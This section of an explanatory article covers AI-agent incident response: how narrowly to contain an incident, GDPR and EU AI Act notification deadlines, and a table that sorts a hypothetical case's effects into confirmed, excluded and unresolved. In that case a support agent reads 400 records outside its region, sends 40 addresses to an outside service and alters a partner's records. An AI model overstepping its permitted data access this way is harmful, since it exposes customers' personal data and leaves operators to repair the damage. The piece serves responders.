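Guidance for responders differs mainly in what to do while the scope of an incident is unknown. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), warns that responders may over- or underestimate the scope because an AI system's connections change while it runs. It recommends limiting containment to the smallest possible unit, such as by blocking one outside service or an agent's writes to memory, while everything else keeps running. It is particularly concerned about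 needless shutdowns of whole systems.

This approach depends on an accurate, current record of how the components are connected. The institute proposes such a record and an AI that would infer the cause of an incident and choose how to contain it. It supports this proposal with hypothetical scenarios and reports no tests. OpenAI's similarly narrow response on July 5 failed within days.

Meghnagi and colleagues, whose guide the Cloud Security Alliance published, also favour graduated containment, but they want the steps for each system written down and rehearsed beforehand. They would rate an incident's severity by the access the agent had as well as by what it did. This method better reflects the possible scope of the damage, and it would probably have given the OpenAI alert of June 27 a higher rating.

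The US incident guide by Nelson and colleagues covers computer systems in general. Under it, responders should estimate an incident's magnitude, then validate the estimate, and protect the integrity of the evidence. The guide doesn't cover which agent to stop. According to the Japanese institute, a separate NIST project, the Cyber AI Profile, calls for analyzing model logs and suspending the autonomy of compromised AI systems. An operator could suspend an agent's autonomy by limiting it to proposing actions that only a person may carry out.

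The advice to contain the smallest unit works best later in an incident. At 10:26 nobody knows whether B is involved, so the responder should suspend both agents and freeze the shared memory, then restore each part once evidence shows it wasn't involved. Pausing a support agent for an hour does little harm, but if an agent manages a hospital's equipment or a bank's open trades, the operator would need a safe manual fallback before suspending so much at once.

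### When the notification clocks start

Legal deadlines usually run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, which can be much later than the violation. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to notify the data-protection authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The company doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A company that only processes the data for another party must inform that party without undue delay.

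European data-protection authorities consider a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. An automatic alert at 10:12 on a Friday therefore doesn't necessarily start the 72-hour reporting period. If a responder confirms the breach at 11:00, the period starts then and ends around 11:00 on Monday.

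Article 33 allows a company to provide information in phases and calls for approximate numbers. The operator can report that A read about 400 records and disclosed at least 40 addresses, say that it is still checking which other fields left the company, and send the rest later. Waiting until the full scope is known would be a mistake. Article 34 covers notices to the affected people and applies when the risk to them is high.

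Article 73 of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The general limit is 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so a hasty fix can cause a legal problem.

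The duty's start date is less clear. In August 2026, Meghnagi and colleagues described the duty as part of a framework that becomes operational in 2026. But an amending law that took effect on July 27 moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 73 may already formally apply, because it is in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements and the Act's general start date was August 2, 2026. But it probably has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. A's operator probably wouldn't have a duty under it anyway, because an ordinary support agent is not normally a high-risk system.

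### The example, sorted

Suppose the responder has finished the five steps by the end of the day. The partner has supplied its log, the address service has not yet replied, and the company's own logs are complete and out of the agents' reach.

| Effect | Status | Evidence, or what would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A read 400 records outside its region | Confirmed | Database query log |
| A read any of the other 11,600 | Excluded | The same log, which A could not alter |
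| The address service received 40 addresses | Confirmed | It returned a corrected version of each |
| The service also received names and telephone numbers | Unresolved | The program version that ran at 10:01 |
| The service kept or passed on the data | Unresolved | Written confirmation from its staff, covering logs and backups |
| The other 360 records left the company | Excluded | Every outgoing request and message is accounted for |
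| A changed 25 of the partner's records | Confirmed | The partner's change log |
| A changed other records there | Excluded | The same log, checked against the company's proxy |
| Three parcels went to the wrong address | Confirmed | The warehouse's label records |
| A stranger opened one of them | Unresolved | The courier returns all three parcels unopened |
| B e-mailed 30 customers | Confirmed | Mail server log |
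| The telephone team used C's call list | Excluded | The telephone system shows no calls to these customers |

Each exclusion depends on a particular log. If the responder later learns that A had a second route to the internet, the 360 records go back to "unresolved". Unresolved items need a deadline, because the service may delete its access logs after a few weeks, and those logs are the best evidence of what it received.

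The operator can write to the 40 customers before it has that evidence. It is going to tell them about their addresses anyway, so it takes little extra effort to assume the worst and add that the service may have received their names and telephone numbers. If the program's code later rules that out, the operator can send a short correction.
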